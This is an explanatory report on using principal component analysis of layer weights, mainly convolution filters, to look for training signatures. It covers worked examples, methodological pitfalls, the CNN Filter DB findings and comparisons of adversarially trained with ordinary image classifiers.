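# Principal component analysis of layer weights: what it can show about how a neural network was trained

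## What it means to apply PCA to a layer

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that takes a set of points, each a list of numbers, and finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. It dates back to Karl Pearson's work in 1901, and scientists mostly use it to reduce data with many variables to a plot with two axes. A neural network's weights are also a long list of numbers, so PCA can be applied to them instead of to the network's data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that treats trained weights as data, and cites work from 2020 and 2021 as its early attempts.

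Researchers run such an analysis in the hope of finding a training signature, which is a regularity in the weights that depends on the data, procedure or goal used to train the network. The signature may not show in the network's ordinary outputs. There is good evidence that such traces exist. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) collected 320,000 snapshots of weights from 16,000 networks that differed in dataset, optimisation procedure, architecture and other choices, then trained further networks to identify those choices from the weights. They could recover a great deal about the training from a small, randomly chosen stretch of consecutive weights.

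However, those further networks were trained on labelled examples, while PCA uses no labels. It ranks directions only by variance, so a PCA plot may not show a trace that a trained classifier detects easily.

### Layers, weights and filters

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, the fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The layer's weight matrix has one row for each neuron, containing that neuron's incoming weights, so 100 neurons with 50 inputs each give a matrix of 100 rows and 50 columns. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the examples.

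Networks for images mostly use convolution layers instead. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The grid is flat only when the input has a single channel, such as the brightness of a grey photograph. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a "3×3 filter" on a three-channel colour image has 27 weights, one 3×3 slice per channel, and that the layer adds the slices' results into one output value. Deeper layers have many more channels.

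Studies of filters tend to count each slice as a separate filter. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) does this, so a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 filters of nine weights each. The rest of this report uses "filter" in this narrow sense.

Two networks can produce the same outputs from very different weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant part of this redundancy to symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the network's function as it was. The best-known case is permutation symmetry: the hidden neurons of a layer can swap places, provided that each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along, and the network still computes exactly the same thing. The reason is that the next layer adds up what the neurons send it, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.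 In the notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), a hidden layer contributes

$$\sum_j \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ its bias, $\mathbf{a}_j$ its outgoing weights and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. Renumbering the neurons changes the weight matrix and leaves the sum alone. The number of equivalent versions grows absurdly fast: ten hidden neurons have 3,628,800 orderings.

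With ReLU, there is a second way to change the weights without changing the network's output, which is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

Symmetries explain only some of the differences between trained networks' weights, since two training runs that start from different random weights can end in weights that no symmetry connects. Networks with similar outputs can also compute different functions. For example, two classifiers can agree on every photograph in a test set and still disagree about an image that an attacker has altered to fool them. Ordinary testing would miss that difference, which is one reason people want to look at the weights.

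### The procedure

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives a short procedure for PCA, which Gavrikov and Keuper apply to filters. The procedure has four steps when interpretation of the results is included.

1. Flatten each 3×3 filter into a list of nine numbers, and stack the $n$ filters as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and 9 columns. (Shlens mostly puts each sample in a column, so his matrices lie on their side by comparison.)
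2. Compute the mean of every column and subtract it. The centred matrix $X^* = X - \bar{X}$ describes the same cloud of points, moved so that its middle sits at zero.
3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred matrix, $X^* = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The SVD factors any matrix into ranked directions and strengths. Here the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, one strength per direction.
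4. Read off the results. The columns of $V$ are the principal components. The rows of $U\Sigma$ hold the scores, each filter's coordinates along those components. The variance along component $i$ is $\sigma_i^2/(n-1)$, and its share of the total, the explained variance, is $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

A component of 3×3 filters is a list of nine numbers, so an analyst can arrange it in a 3×3 grid and view it as a small image. Gavrikov and Keuper call the scores "coefficients" and locate them in the rows of $U$, although their formula for rebuilding a filter from its components works only with the rows of $U\Sigma$. This can confuse readers who compare papers. A plot of $U$ alone shows the same cloud with every axis rescaled to the same spread.

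### Four filters, two networks

Filters with only two weights keep the arithmetic in view. Take (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Both columns already average zero, so centring changes nothing. Multiplying the transposed matrix by the matrix gives

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 18 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2, without turning either. Scaled to length one, these directions are the principal components, and the factors are the squared singular values. The factors sum to 20, so the first component carries 90% of the variance and the second 10%. The first component measures whether the two weights are jointly positive or jointly negative, and the second measures which weight is larger.

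Now suppose that (2, 1) and (−1, −2) come from network A and the other two filters from network B.

| Filter | Network | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2) | B | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (−1, −2) | A | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| (−2, −1) | B | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The networks are indistinguishable on the first component, since each has one filter at 2.12 and one at −2.12. The second component separates them completely, so someone who kept only the first because it explains nine tenths of the variance would lose the whole difference between A and B.

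The components with the largest variance need not be the ones that distinguish A from B, because PCA doesn't use those labels and most of the variation among a network's filters may be common to every network. Shlens lists the idea that large variance means interesting structure as one of PCA's assumptions, and calls it a "strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption". Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of groups of real filters partly supports him. The first component showed the largest average shift between groups, but the sixth of nine came next, ahead of the third and the second.

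An analyst can look at all the components when there are only nine. A layer of a language model can have thousands, and the low-ranked ones may also have variances below the noise edge, which is the largest variance expected from PCA on purely random weights of the same shape.

### Signs, means and scales

Three features of the method affect how much anyone should read into such a plot, and the same four filters illustrate them.

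The sign of a component is arbitrary. The directions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on one line, and software may return either. Switching from one to the other changes the sign of every score on that component and mirrors the plot. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) shows that this matters for repeated analyses, because a score can jump from positive to negative between runs while its size stays the same. Which of two points lies further to the right therefore means nothing, but the fact that they lie on opposite sides may mean a lot. When two components have exactly equal variance, their directions are arbitrary too. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges in molecules, notes that rotating them by any angle within their shared plane gives equally good components.

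Leaving out the centring changes what the first direction describes. Suppose we add 5 to every weight in the example, so that the filters become (7, 6), (6, 7), (4, 3) and (3, 4). The cloud keeps its shape, so PCA with centring still gives 90% and 10%. An SVD without centring gives the first direction 99%, because its share now also reflects the distance from zero to the middle of the cloud. Such a high share can therefore mean little more than that the average filter is not zero. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) mentions the folklore among users of the method that the first direction of an uncentred SVD accounts for the mean, and examines when the centred and uncentred results agree. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that on real data the first uncentred direction is almost parallel to the mean.

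Rescaling also matters, and with weights it is the awkward one of the three. If the filters (1, 2) and (−1, −2) in the original set of four are multiplied by three, a ReLU network behaves exactly as before as long as the outgoing weights of those two filters are divided by three. PCA still gives a different result, because larger rows have more influence on the components. The first component turns from 45 degrees to about 60, towards the enlarged filters, and its share of the variance rises to 97%. The gap between A and B on the second component shrinks from 1.41 to 0.69.

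One remedy is to bring all rows to a common scale first. In their study of filter structure, Gavrikov and Keuper divide each filter by its largest absolute weight, which would completely undo the tripling here. It would also remove any signature in the size of the filters, so neither choice is neutral. Rescaling a column (one weight position across all filters) is a different operation, but it also changes the result of a PCA based on plain variances and covariances, like this one. *Seven confluence principles* gives the example of doubling a variable. There is less reason to rescale columns with filters, since the nine positions of a grid share the same units.

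### Three computations under one name

"PCA of the weights" can refer to three different computations, each used to answer a different question. A result from one does not apply to the others.

**Filters or neurons as points.** Each row of the matrix is one filter or one neuron of a layer, as in the worked example. Each network then appears as a cloud of points, and PCA can show whether clouds from differently trained networks differ in position or shape. This comparison requires each column to mean the same thing in every row. Convolution filters meet this requirement because, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains, permutation symmetry reorders the channels of a layer but moves each grid of weights as a whole. The top-left weight stays in the top-left position, so filters from hundreds of networks can go into one matrix. In a fully connected layer, the columns correspond to the neurons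 of the previous layer, whose order is arbitrary, so they generally don't match across separate training runs. They do match in a first layer that reads the same inputs in the same order, and usually also in models that all descend from one base model.

**Whole networks as points.** An analyst flattens the weights of each network, or of the same layer in each network, into one long row, so that each network becomes a single point. The analyst then checks whether networks with the same training history lie close together. *MLDS* (2021) describes data of this form, with networks labelled by the simulated machine or automaton that supplied their training data. With five classes and 1,000 networks in each, four standard classifiers identified the right class for between 87% and 100% of the networks. With 100 classes, the best classifier was right for 46% and a decision tree for only 3%, compared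 with 1% for guessing. The weights contained the information in both cases, but how much of it was recovered depended on the classifier. The main problem with this approach is permutation symmetry, because two networks that behave identically can be represented by points that are far apart.

Some practitioners doubt that PCA suits flattened weights. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* rules it out because weights are "typically too high-dimensional". This seems too strong as a claim about computation, since twenty networks, once centred, span at most 19 dimensions however many weights they have, and an SVD of twenty rows takes little compute. The objection has more force statistically, because it is hard to predict from twenty points in a million-dimensional space where the next network would fall. The post instead runs PCA on one network's losses (its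 errors) on a fixed set of examples, with a dot for each successive checkpoint. The resulting plot can look like a PCA of weights, but it shows changes in the network's behaviour and uses no weights.

Plots of whole networks often use UMAP instead of PCA, as *MLDS* does. UMAP is a non-linear method that links each high-dimensional point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that those neighbours stay close. It can follow curved arrangements that PCA flattens because PCA's axes are straight. However, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) acknowledge in *UMAP* that their method's axes have no specific meaning, that its layout differs from run to run, and that it can find structure in pure noise, especially in small samples.

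**The SVD of a weight difference.** The third computation starts from two versions of one model, a base model and a copy that has had further training (fine-tuning). Subtracting the base weights of a layer from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight difference, $\Delta W$, and the SVD splits it into ranked pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^{\top} + \dots$$

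Here PCA is applied to the change in the layer's weights rather than to a cloud of samples. Each piece of that change pairs an input direction, $\mathbf{v}_i$, with an output direction, $\mathbf{u}_i$. For an input of length one along $\mathbf{v}_i$, fine-tuning has moved the layer's output by $\sigma_i$ along $\mathbf{u}_i$, leaving aside any change in the biases. The aim is to find which changes fine-tuning made and whether a few directions hold most of them.

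Analysts usually skip centring for a weight difference, because zero there means that the weight did not change. Suppose that fine-tuning adds (1, 1) to the incoming weights of each of four neurons. The uncentred SVD gives one direction with a singular value of 2.83, which accounts for the entire change. Centring would subtract the column means and leave a matrix of zeros, so the change would disappear from the analysis. The shares from an uncentred SVD of a weight difference are shares of the squared size of the change, not explained variance in the strict sense, so 90% from a weight difference is not comparable with 90% from a cloud of filters.

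The sign ambiguity also applies here, except that $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ can only flip together. *ISO* (2026), which compares the weights of several specialised models with those of their base, warns that if the signs aren't aligned first, subtracting one model's direction from another's can give a vector of length close to two, the largest possible, even when the direction has barely changed.

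## 1.4 billion filters from 647 image networks

CNN Filter DB is the largest study that treats filters as points. Gavrikov and Keuper built it by collecting 1,464,797,156 filters of size 3×3 from 21,436 layers of 647 image networks. The networks performed 11 tasks, including classifying images, outlining objects and generating new pictures. They were trained on 71 datasets, which Gavrikov and Keuper sorted by hand into 16 kinds of image, such as faces, medical X-rays and astronomy. More than half of the networks (355) were classifiers trained on ImageNet1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

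Gavrikov and Keuper wanted to help people adapt pretrained networks to new tasks by finding networks whose training resembled those tasks, and they expected filters to be easier to compare than the original training images. The same data can be used to look for training signatures. If a network's task or images affected the shapes of its filters, groups of networks trained differently should have different scores. The scores were mostly similar, and several of the groups that did differ had something other than their task or images in common.

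### From filters to a distance between groups

Gavrikov and Keuper divide each filter by its largest absolute weight and then run PCA, which gives nine components. Centring changes little here because the nine weights of the full dataset's average filter are all between −0.036 and −0.045, while the largest weight in each rescaled filter is 1 or −1.

To compare two groups, they place both on the same components and make a histogram of each group's scores on each component, with 70 bins of equal width. The distance between groups $P$ and $Q$ is

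$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)=\sum_x P_i(x)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}.$$

Here $P_i(x)$ is the share of group $P$'s filters whose score on component $i$ falls into bin $x$, and $\hat a_i$ is the explained variance of that component. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the formula adds the values for both orders. Because the explained variances sum to one, $D$ is a weighted average over the nine components. Every bin has a small minimum value, which keeps the logarithm defined when a bin is empty in one group.

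For example, suppose there are only two bins and one group has half its filters in each. The two-way divergence (with natural logarithms) between this group and one with a 60–40 split is 0.04. For a 90–10 split, it is 0.88.

A batch of near-identical filters can raise $D$ a great deal, even when the two groups' other filters are distributed alike. For example, if half of one group's filters fall into a single bin out of 70 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 69, the divergence from a group spread evenly over all 70 is about 2.06.

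$D$ also does not detect differences that involve two components at once. A group with scores (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same histogram on each component as a group with scores (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so $D$ is zero even though the groups share no filters. A scatter plot of the two components would show the difference, which is a good reason to look at the plots as well as the distances.

### Entropy and degenerate layers

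Gavrikov and Keuper use another measure to describe one layer on its own. They run PCA on the layer's filters and compute the entropy of the explained variances:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one component holds all the variance, because every filter is then a scaled version of one pattern (after centring). It reaches its maximum, $\log_{10}9$ or about 0.954, when all nine components hold equal shares. A layer with 67% of its variance on one component and the rest spread evenly over the other eight has an entropy of about 0.57.

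The average over all layers in the dataset is 0.69. It falls with depth, from 0.75 to 0.5. At those values, the first component would hold half of the variance in early layers and about 73% in late ones, if the other components shared the rest equally.

Low entropy is one of three faults that Gavrikov and Keuper call "degenerate". A layer can also be sparse, meaning that in many of its filters all nine weights are close to zero. The third fault is randomness, where the filters look untrained and the entropy is close to its maximum. To set the threshold for randomness, they drew sets of 2 to about two million random filters, repeated each draw 1,000 times and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies. On that curve, a layer of 64 filters counts as random if its entropy is above about 0.905, and a layer of 8,192 if it is above about 0.95. The measure means little for layers with only a few filters.

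Entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread, which is not quite the same as how many different filters there are. If every filter in a layer had a single non-zero weight, and all nine positions and both signs were equally common, the layer would contain only 18 patterns, yet its variance would be the same in every direction. Its entropy would be the maximum of 0.954, and the test would classify the layer as random.

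Sparsity varies widely between layers. In 56.5% of them, fewer than one filter in a hundred is sparse, while in 9.9% more than half are. The sparsest layers came from networks that Gavrikov and Keuper had deliberately made too large, by training standard designs on small, easy images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes, a ResNet with 152 layers was less accurate (93.5%) than one with nine (94.8%). In these oversized networks, deeper layers were sparser, and the entropy of the deepest layers approached zero.

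Gavrikov and Keuper came close to a clean test for a training signature by training identical networks with identical settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has as many images of the same size but ten times as many classes. The filters in the CIFAR-10 networks became sparse and repetitive faster as depth increased. The filters thus carried a trace of the dataset, but that trace seems to reflect the difficulty of the problem, so a different dataset of equal difficulty might well leave the same one. Networks trained to resist altered images also had more diverse filters than ordinary networks, a difference that the next section examines.

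### Four shapes of score plot

Scatter plots of one component's scores against another's fell into four types, to which Gavrikov and Keuper gave names.

| Shape | Appearance | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | A round cloud, bell-shaped along both axes | No marked sparsity or repetition, though the filters may be untrained |
| Spikes | Dense local spots | Many similar filters |
| Symbols | Lopsided or many-peaked clouds that resemble written signs | Repetition or heavy sparsity |
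| Point | Nearly everything at the centre | Sparse filters |

Medical CT networks produced spikes, and oversized networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, produced a point. The symbols came from a much more capable network, a very large EfficientNet classifier first trained on the JFT-300M image collection, so an odd-looking plot doesn't prove that a network is bad.

A sun (a roughly round cloud of scores) is ambiguous too, because well-trained and untrained filters can both produce one. Gavrikov and Keuper saved a ResNet-9 every ten epochs (passes through the training images) while it learned CIFAR-10. Its filters' scores started out bell-shaped on every component because the initial weights were random. During training, the spread stayed about the same along the leading components but shrank along the minor ones, and a trained network's cloud can stay roughly round through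 these changes. The entropy test helps tell the two cases apart. Gavrikov and Keuper also used the bell-shaped starting pattern to discard models whose trained weights had failed to load.

The published formula divides every filter by its largest weight unless all its weights are exactly zero. A filter with tiny but non-zero weights is therefore scaled up to full size like any other. The central pile should contain only filters whose weights are all exactly zero, while filters that are merely close to zero contribute whatever shape their small weights form.

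### Which groups separated

Networks that classify images, outline objects, detect objects or generate images had similar score distributions. This is partly to be expected, because networks for the last three tasks typically contain a classification network as a component.

The clear exception was the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's filters varied almost equally in all nine directions, and by the entropy test they were close to random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that successful training leaves the discriminator "confused", since by the end it can no longer tell real images from generated ones. That explains its outputs better than its weights, because a discriminator could lose this ability without its filters returning to a random state. Weights that had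 never moved far from their starting values would also look close to random.

The kind of image made little difference either. There were a few outliers, most with ordinary explanations. The plants group contained only one network, the handwriting group contained only oversized networks, and the textures group depended on a GAN discriminator. Medical networks had conspicuous spikes.

Two ResNet-50 networks were trained on computer-generated fractal patterns instead of photographs. Their scores spread unusually widely on the first component, and the spread did not narrow towards the last components as it did in other groups. Their layers were also less degenerate than average, which makes the difference harder to attribute to degeneracy. It looks like a real effect of the training images, but the sample is only two networks of the same design.

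Within a network, filter distributions differed more the further apart two layers were, and the last tenth of the layers differed most from the rest. Classifiers differed from one another in their first layers as well as their last. This goes against the usual advice to keep the early layers fixed when fine-tuning, which assumes that those layers are much the same in every network.

*An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier stage of the project based on 391 networks, found the largest differences between individual architectures. Within one family, such as ResNet classifiers, differences were negligible apart from a few very sparse members. A plot like this may therefore show a network's design more readily than its training data. The earlier paper also reported larger shifts between tasks, even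 for related architectures and the same data. The analysis of 647 networks instead found that the task hardly matters, so the group comparisons evidently depended on which networks were in the collection.

Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge several such biases. Classifiers and natural photographs dominate the data. Some tasks occur only with certain kinds of image, so the effects of task and image type are hard to separate. Degenerate layers also distort the distances.

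The networks also vary widely in size, so a group's pooled histogram mostly reflects its largest members. They range from a small MobileNetV3 with 224 filters to a wide residual network with 46,075,952. Thirteen wide CIFAR classifiers, all from a leaderboard for robust networks, supply about 27% of the filters in the dataset.

As the previous section noted, the networks did not always differ more on components that explained more variance. Averaged over all pairs of networks, the divergence was 0.90 on the first component, 0.58 on the second and 0.78 on the sixth. The most extreme outliers were on the sixth. A plot of the first two components would miss them, and $D$ gives them less weight because a sixth-ranked component can never hold more than a sixth of the variance. The components themselves looked much the same in most groups, apart from changes in order and sign.

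### Retraining with new random seeds

A difference between two groups of networks is hard to interpret without knowing how much networks differ by chance. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore retrained some networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights. Ten copies of ResNet-9 reached accuracies between 94.6% and 94.9%, and their filter distributions differed by less than 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a compact network, the differences went up to 0.026, about fifty times as much.

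They attribute the gap to the loss surface, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill on this surface. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are thought to make the surface smoother. On a rougher surface, different training runs could end with different weights.

Differences in sample size may account for much of the gap. Two random samples of $N$ filters from the same distribution, sorted into 70 bins, differ by roughly $2\times 69/N$ on this measure. ResNet-9 has 729,280 filters of size 3×3, which gives a chance difference of about 0.0002. MobileNetV2 has only 7,232, which gives about 0.019, most of the reported 0.026. The estimate is rough because it treats the filters of one network as independent samples.

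Whatever its cause, the difference between seeds is a baseline for judging the size of other differences. Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that the precision of the stored numbers caused the spikes, so they retrained their small-image networks with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. They found marginal shifts, which for ResNet-9 and MobileNetV2 were no larger than those from changing the seed.

### Do degenerate layers explain the differences?

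Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that most of the shifts come from degenerate layers, "rather than an actual difference in structure". If they are right, many patterns in such plots that look like training signatures only show that the network had more capacity than it needed. Oversized networks would then look alike even if they were trained on quite different images, and the plots would show little about the training data of networks of suitable size.

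They tried to confirm this by removing the degenerate layers and repeating the comparisons, but found no clear correlation between the share of such layers in a group and the group's average distance from the others. They attribute this to the lack of well-founded thresholds. Sparsity produces a tall peak at the centre of a histogram, and the distances changed considerably with the sparsity cut-off.

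The rule for removing layers may also have missed those most likely to cause the spikes. Read in the usual order of operations, it removes a layer that looks random, or one that has both an entropy below 0.5 and at least 14% sparse filters. It therefore keeps a layer full of repeated filters with non-zero weights, even though repeated filters produce spikes. The correlation was also based on only 11 tasks and 16 kinds of image. The explanation remains unproven, but the failed check is only weak evidence against it.

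*Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) provided a better test by plotting each family of medical networks separately. The spikes came only from CompNet, a set of three networks for outlining the brain in MRI scans. CompNet had many convolutions, so its filters made up a large share of the pooled histogram. Some of its layers contained filters with only two distinct weight values, which would account for the spikes. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that a particular branch of the architecture learned these filters, but they could not confirm it because the code was too tangled.

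The study then compared networks of the same design trained on different kinds of image. U-Nets, a common design for outlining objects, differed little between medical scans and pictures of cars, but the one trained on seismic data was strikingly different. Among the DenseNet-121 classifiers, the most noticeable outlier was trained on one set of pneumonia X-rays. It differed from the other chest X-ray networks as well as from the one trained on photographs. Another X-ray classifier was almost entirely sparse, with about 12,900 usable filters, or 1% of the total.

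These comparisons show that medical images did not cause the original outlier, and they support the suspicion that architecture and excess capacity explain much of the shift. They do not explain the shifts in the seismic U-Net or the pneumonia network. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that different degrees of overparameterisation may explain such remaining shifts, but leave this to future work. They also give no statistical test for the differences they call insignificant, only heatmaps of the distances between a few networks.

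### Later studies of filter clusters

Later work mostly concerns depthwise-separable layers. An ordinary convolution layer adds up the results of its slices, which mixes patterns within a channel with combinations across channels. A depthwise-separable layer first scans each channel with its own filter, then combines the channels with 1×1 filters.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Unseen* that depthwise filters have recognisable patterns even in the deepest layers, whereas ordinary filters looked unstructured to them. They ran PCA on the 7×7 filters of ConvNeXt, a modern network that uses depthwise filters, and saw distinct clusters when they plotted the first three components. The most common patterns resemble a bright spot with a dark surround, its reverse, or an edge. These patterns are close to a difference of two Gaussian bell curves and its derivatives,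 which neuroscientists use to model the early stages of animal vision.

Babaiee and colleagues used PCA only for a first look at the filters. To sort more than a million filters of each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress each filter to a single number. They labelled ranges of that number by eye and counted a 7×7 filter as sorted if its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. This sorted 98% of the filters in one version of ConvNeXtV2, 95% in ConvNeXt, 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer.

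Networks of the same architecture had largely the same proportions of each pattern, whatever their size, and training on a much larger version of ImageNet hardly changed these proportions. This agrees well with CNN Filter DB, where a network's design also mattered more than its data.

Gavrikov and Keuper interpret dense spots in a score plot as a sign of degenerate layers, but in the other study's depthwise networks, more accurate models generally had more filters that fitted the clusters. The noisiest filters belonged to ConvMixer, the least accurate of the main designs compared. Clusters may mean wasted capacity in one type of layer and good training in another, so a spiky plot alone does not show that a layer is defective.

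Nearly all of CNN Filter DB concerns 3×3 filters, whose small size may hide some of this structure. The autoencoder fitted 3×3 filters poorly, so Babaiee and colleagues used k-means, a simpler clustering method, which recovered similar spots and edges in MobileNetV3. They suspect that angles between filters are too small in so few dimensions. A quick calculation supports this. Subtracting each filter's own average leaves 48 free dimensions in a 7×7 filter and eight in a 3×3 filter. The typical cosine between two unrelated directions is about 0.14 in 48 dimensions but 0.35 in eight, so chance resemblance is far more common among 3×3 filters.

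Moving filters from one network to another tests their similarity without relying on a plot. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made half. They then moved its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained everything else on the natural half. The new network's accuracy was 86.9%, the same as that of a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

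Filters also transferred between datasets as different as food photographs and pets. Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, regardless of how much the subjects differed. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its performance when all 49 of its transferred layers were frozen, while smaller ResNets lost considerably more.

These results support the claim that filters can be used for much the same purposes. They are weaker evidence that training leaves no trace in the filters. The rest of the network was fully trained with the borrowed filters in place and could adjust to them, so two sets of filters could work equally well and still be easy to tell apart on some principal component.

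Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, go further and argue that most depthwise filters are versions of eight patterns, differing only in scale and an added constant. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that idealised Gaussian-type filters describe the eight patterns well, and that networks perform almost as well when these filters replace the learned ones.

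*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) computed the principal directions of spatial filters and found them similar across datasets and depths. The same directions appeared, slightly distorted, in networks trained on ImageNet with random labels, which have nothing to do with the pictures and can only be memorised. A network that has learned nothing general about its categories can therefore have similar components to one that has, although the filters' scores along those components may still differ.

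The study infers that most learning takes place along the channels, in how a layer combines its 3×3 slices. But CNN Filter DB separates every layer into these slices and pools them before the PCA, which discards the information about how each layer combines them.

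## Adversarially trained and ordinarily trained image classifiers

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a leading defence. At each step, an attack searches for the small change to a training image that increases the network's error most, and the network then learns from the altered image. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

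$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the error on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that the attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$.

CNN Filter DB had compared a few robust networks with a mixed collection of ordinary ones. For a fairer comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, took 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry against the same attacks. They then trained an ordinary counterpart for each of the models' 13 architectures. The 71 models contain 615,863,744 3×3 filters and were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet1k.

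### One set of components for both groups

Near-zero filters had distorted the distances in the first study, so this time Gavrikov and Keuper removed every filter whose largest weight was at most 1% of the largest weight in its layer. They scaled and centred the remaining filters as before.

They first ran PCA separately on the ordinary filters, the robust filters and both together. The components hardly differed, apart from arbitrary changes of sign. The variance along them did, as the percentages from Gavrikov and Keuper show:

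| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 67 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust models | 39 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All models | 49 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The entropy measure from the previous section is about 0.52 for the ordinary row and 0.75 for the robust row, out of a maximum of 0.954, so robust models use the same nine patterns in more even proportions. However, scaling the largest weight to 1 exaggerates some patterns. A flat filter with nine equal weights then has nine times the squared length of a filter with a single non-zero weight, so flat filters have a large influence on the explained variance.

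As in the first study, Gavrikov and Keuper then fitted principal components to all the filters together, projected both groups onto them, and compared the groups' score distributions with the same weighted divergence.

| Dataset | Divergence | Ordinary models, clean images | Robust models, clean images | Robust models, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% |
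| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet1k | 0.01 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% |

The last three columns give average accuracies. In the two-bin example from the previous section, a divergence of 0.55 corresponds to an 84–16 split, 0.16 to about 70–30, and 0.01 to 55–45. The CIFAR-10 difference is about twenty times the largest difference that changing the random seed produced in MobileNetV2 in the first study. The ImageNet difference is smaller than that largest seed difference.

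### Deep layers

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into tenths by depth and repeated the comparison. Apart from the first layer, the two groups differed little until late in the network. The difference peaked in the last fifth of the layers for both CIFAR datasets, and in the eighth tenth for ImageNet, where it was minimal after that.

When plotted, most of the filters in the last convolution layer of an ordinary WideResNet-34-10, a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, looked like a Gaussian blur. The filters of a robust network with the same architecture were much more varied. Several other deep layers showed the same contrast. Deep layers contain many filters, so their blurs probably account for much of the 67% on the first component of the ordinary models.

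Robust networks also had fewer near-zero filters, and their entropy started to fall later and fell less. A third measure compares whole filterbanks, each made up of all the slices that feed one output channel. It equals 1 when every pair of filterbanks in a layer is perpendicular and 0 when they are all parallel. It rose with depth in robust models until the last tenth of the network, but eventually declined in ordinary models. Unlike the PCA, this measure preserves the link between slices in the same filterbank.

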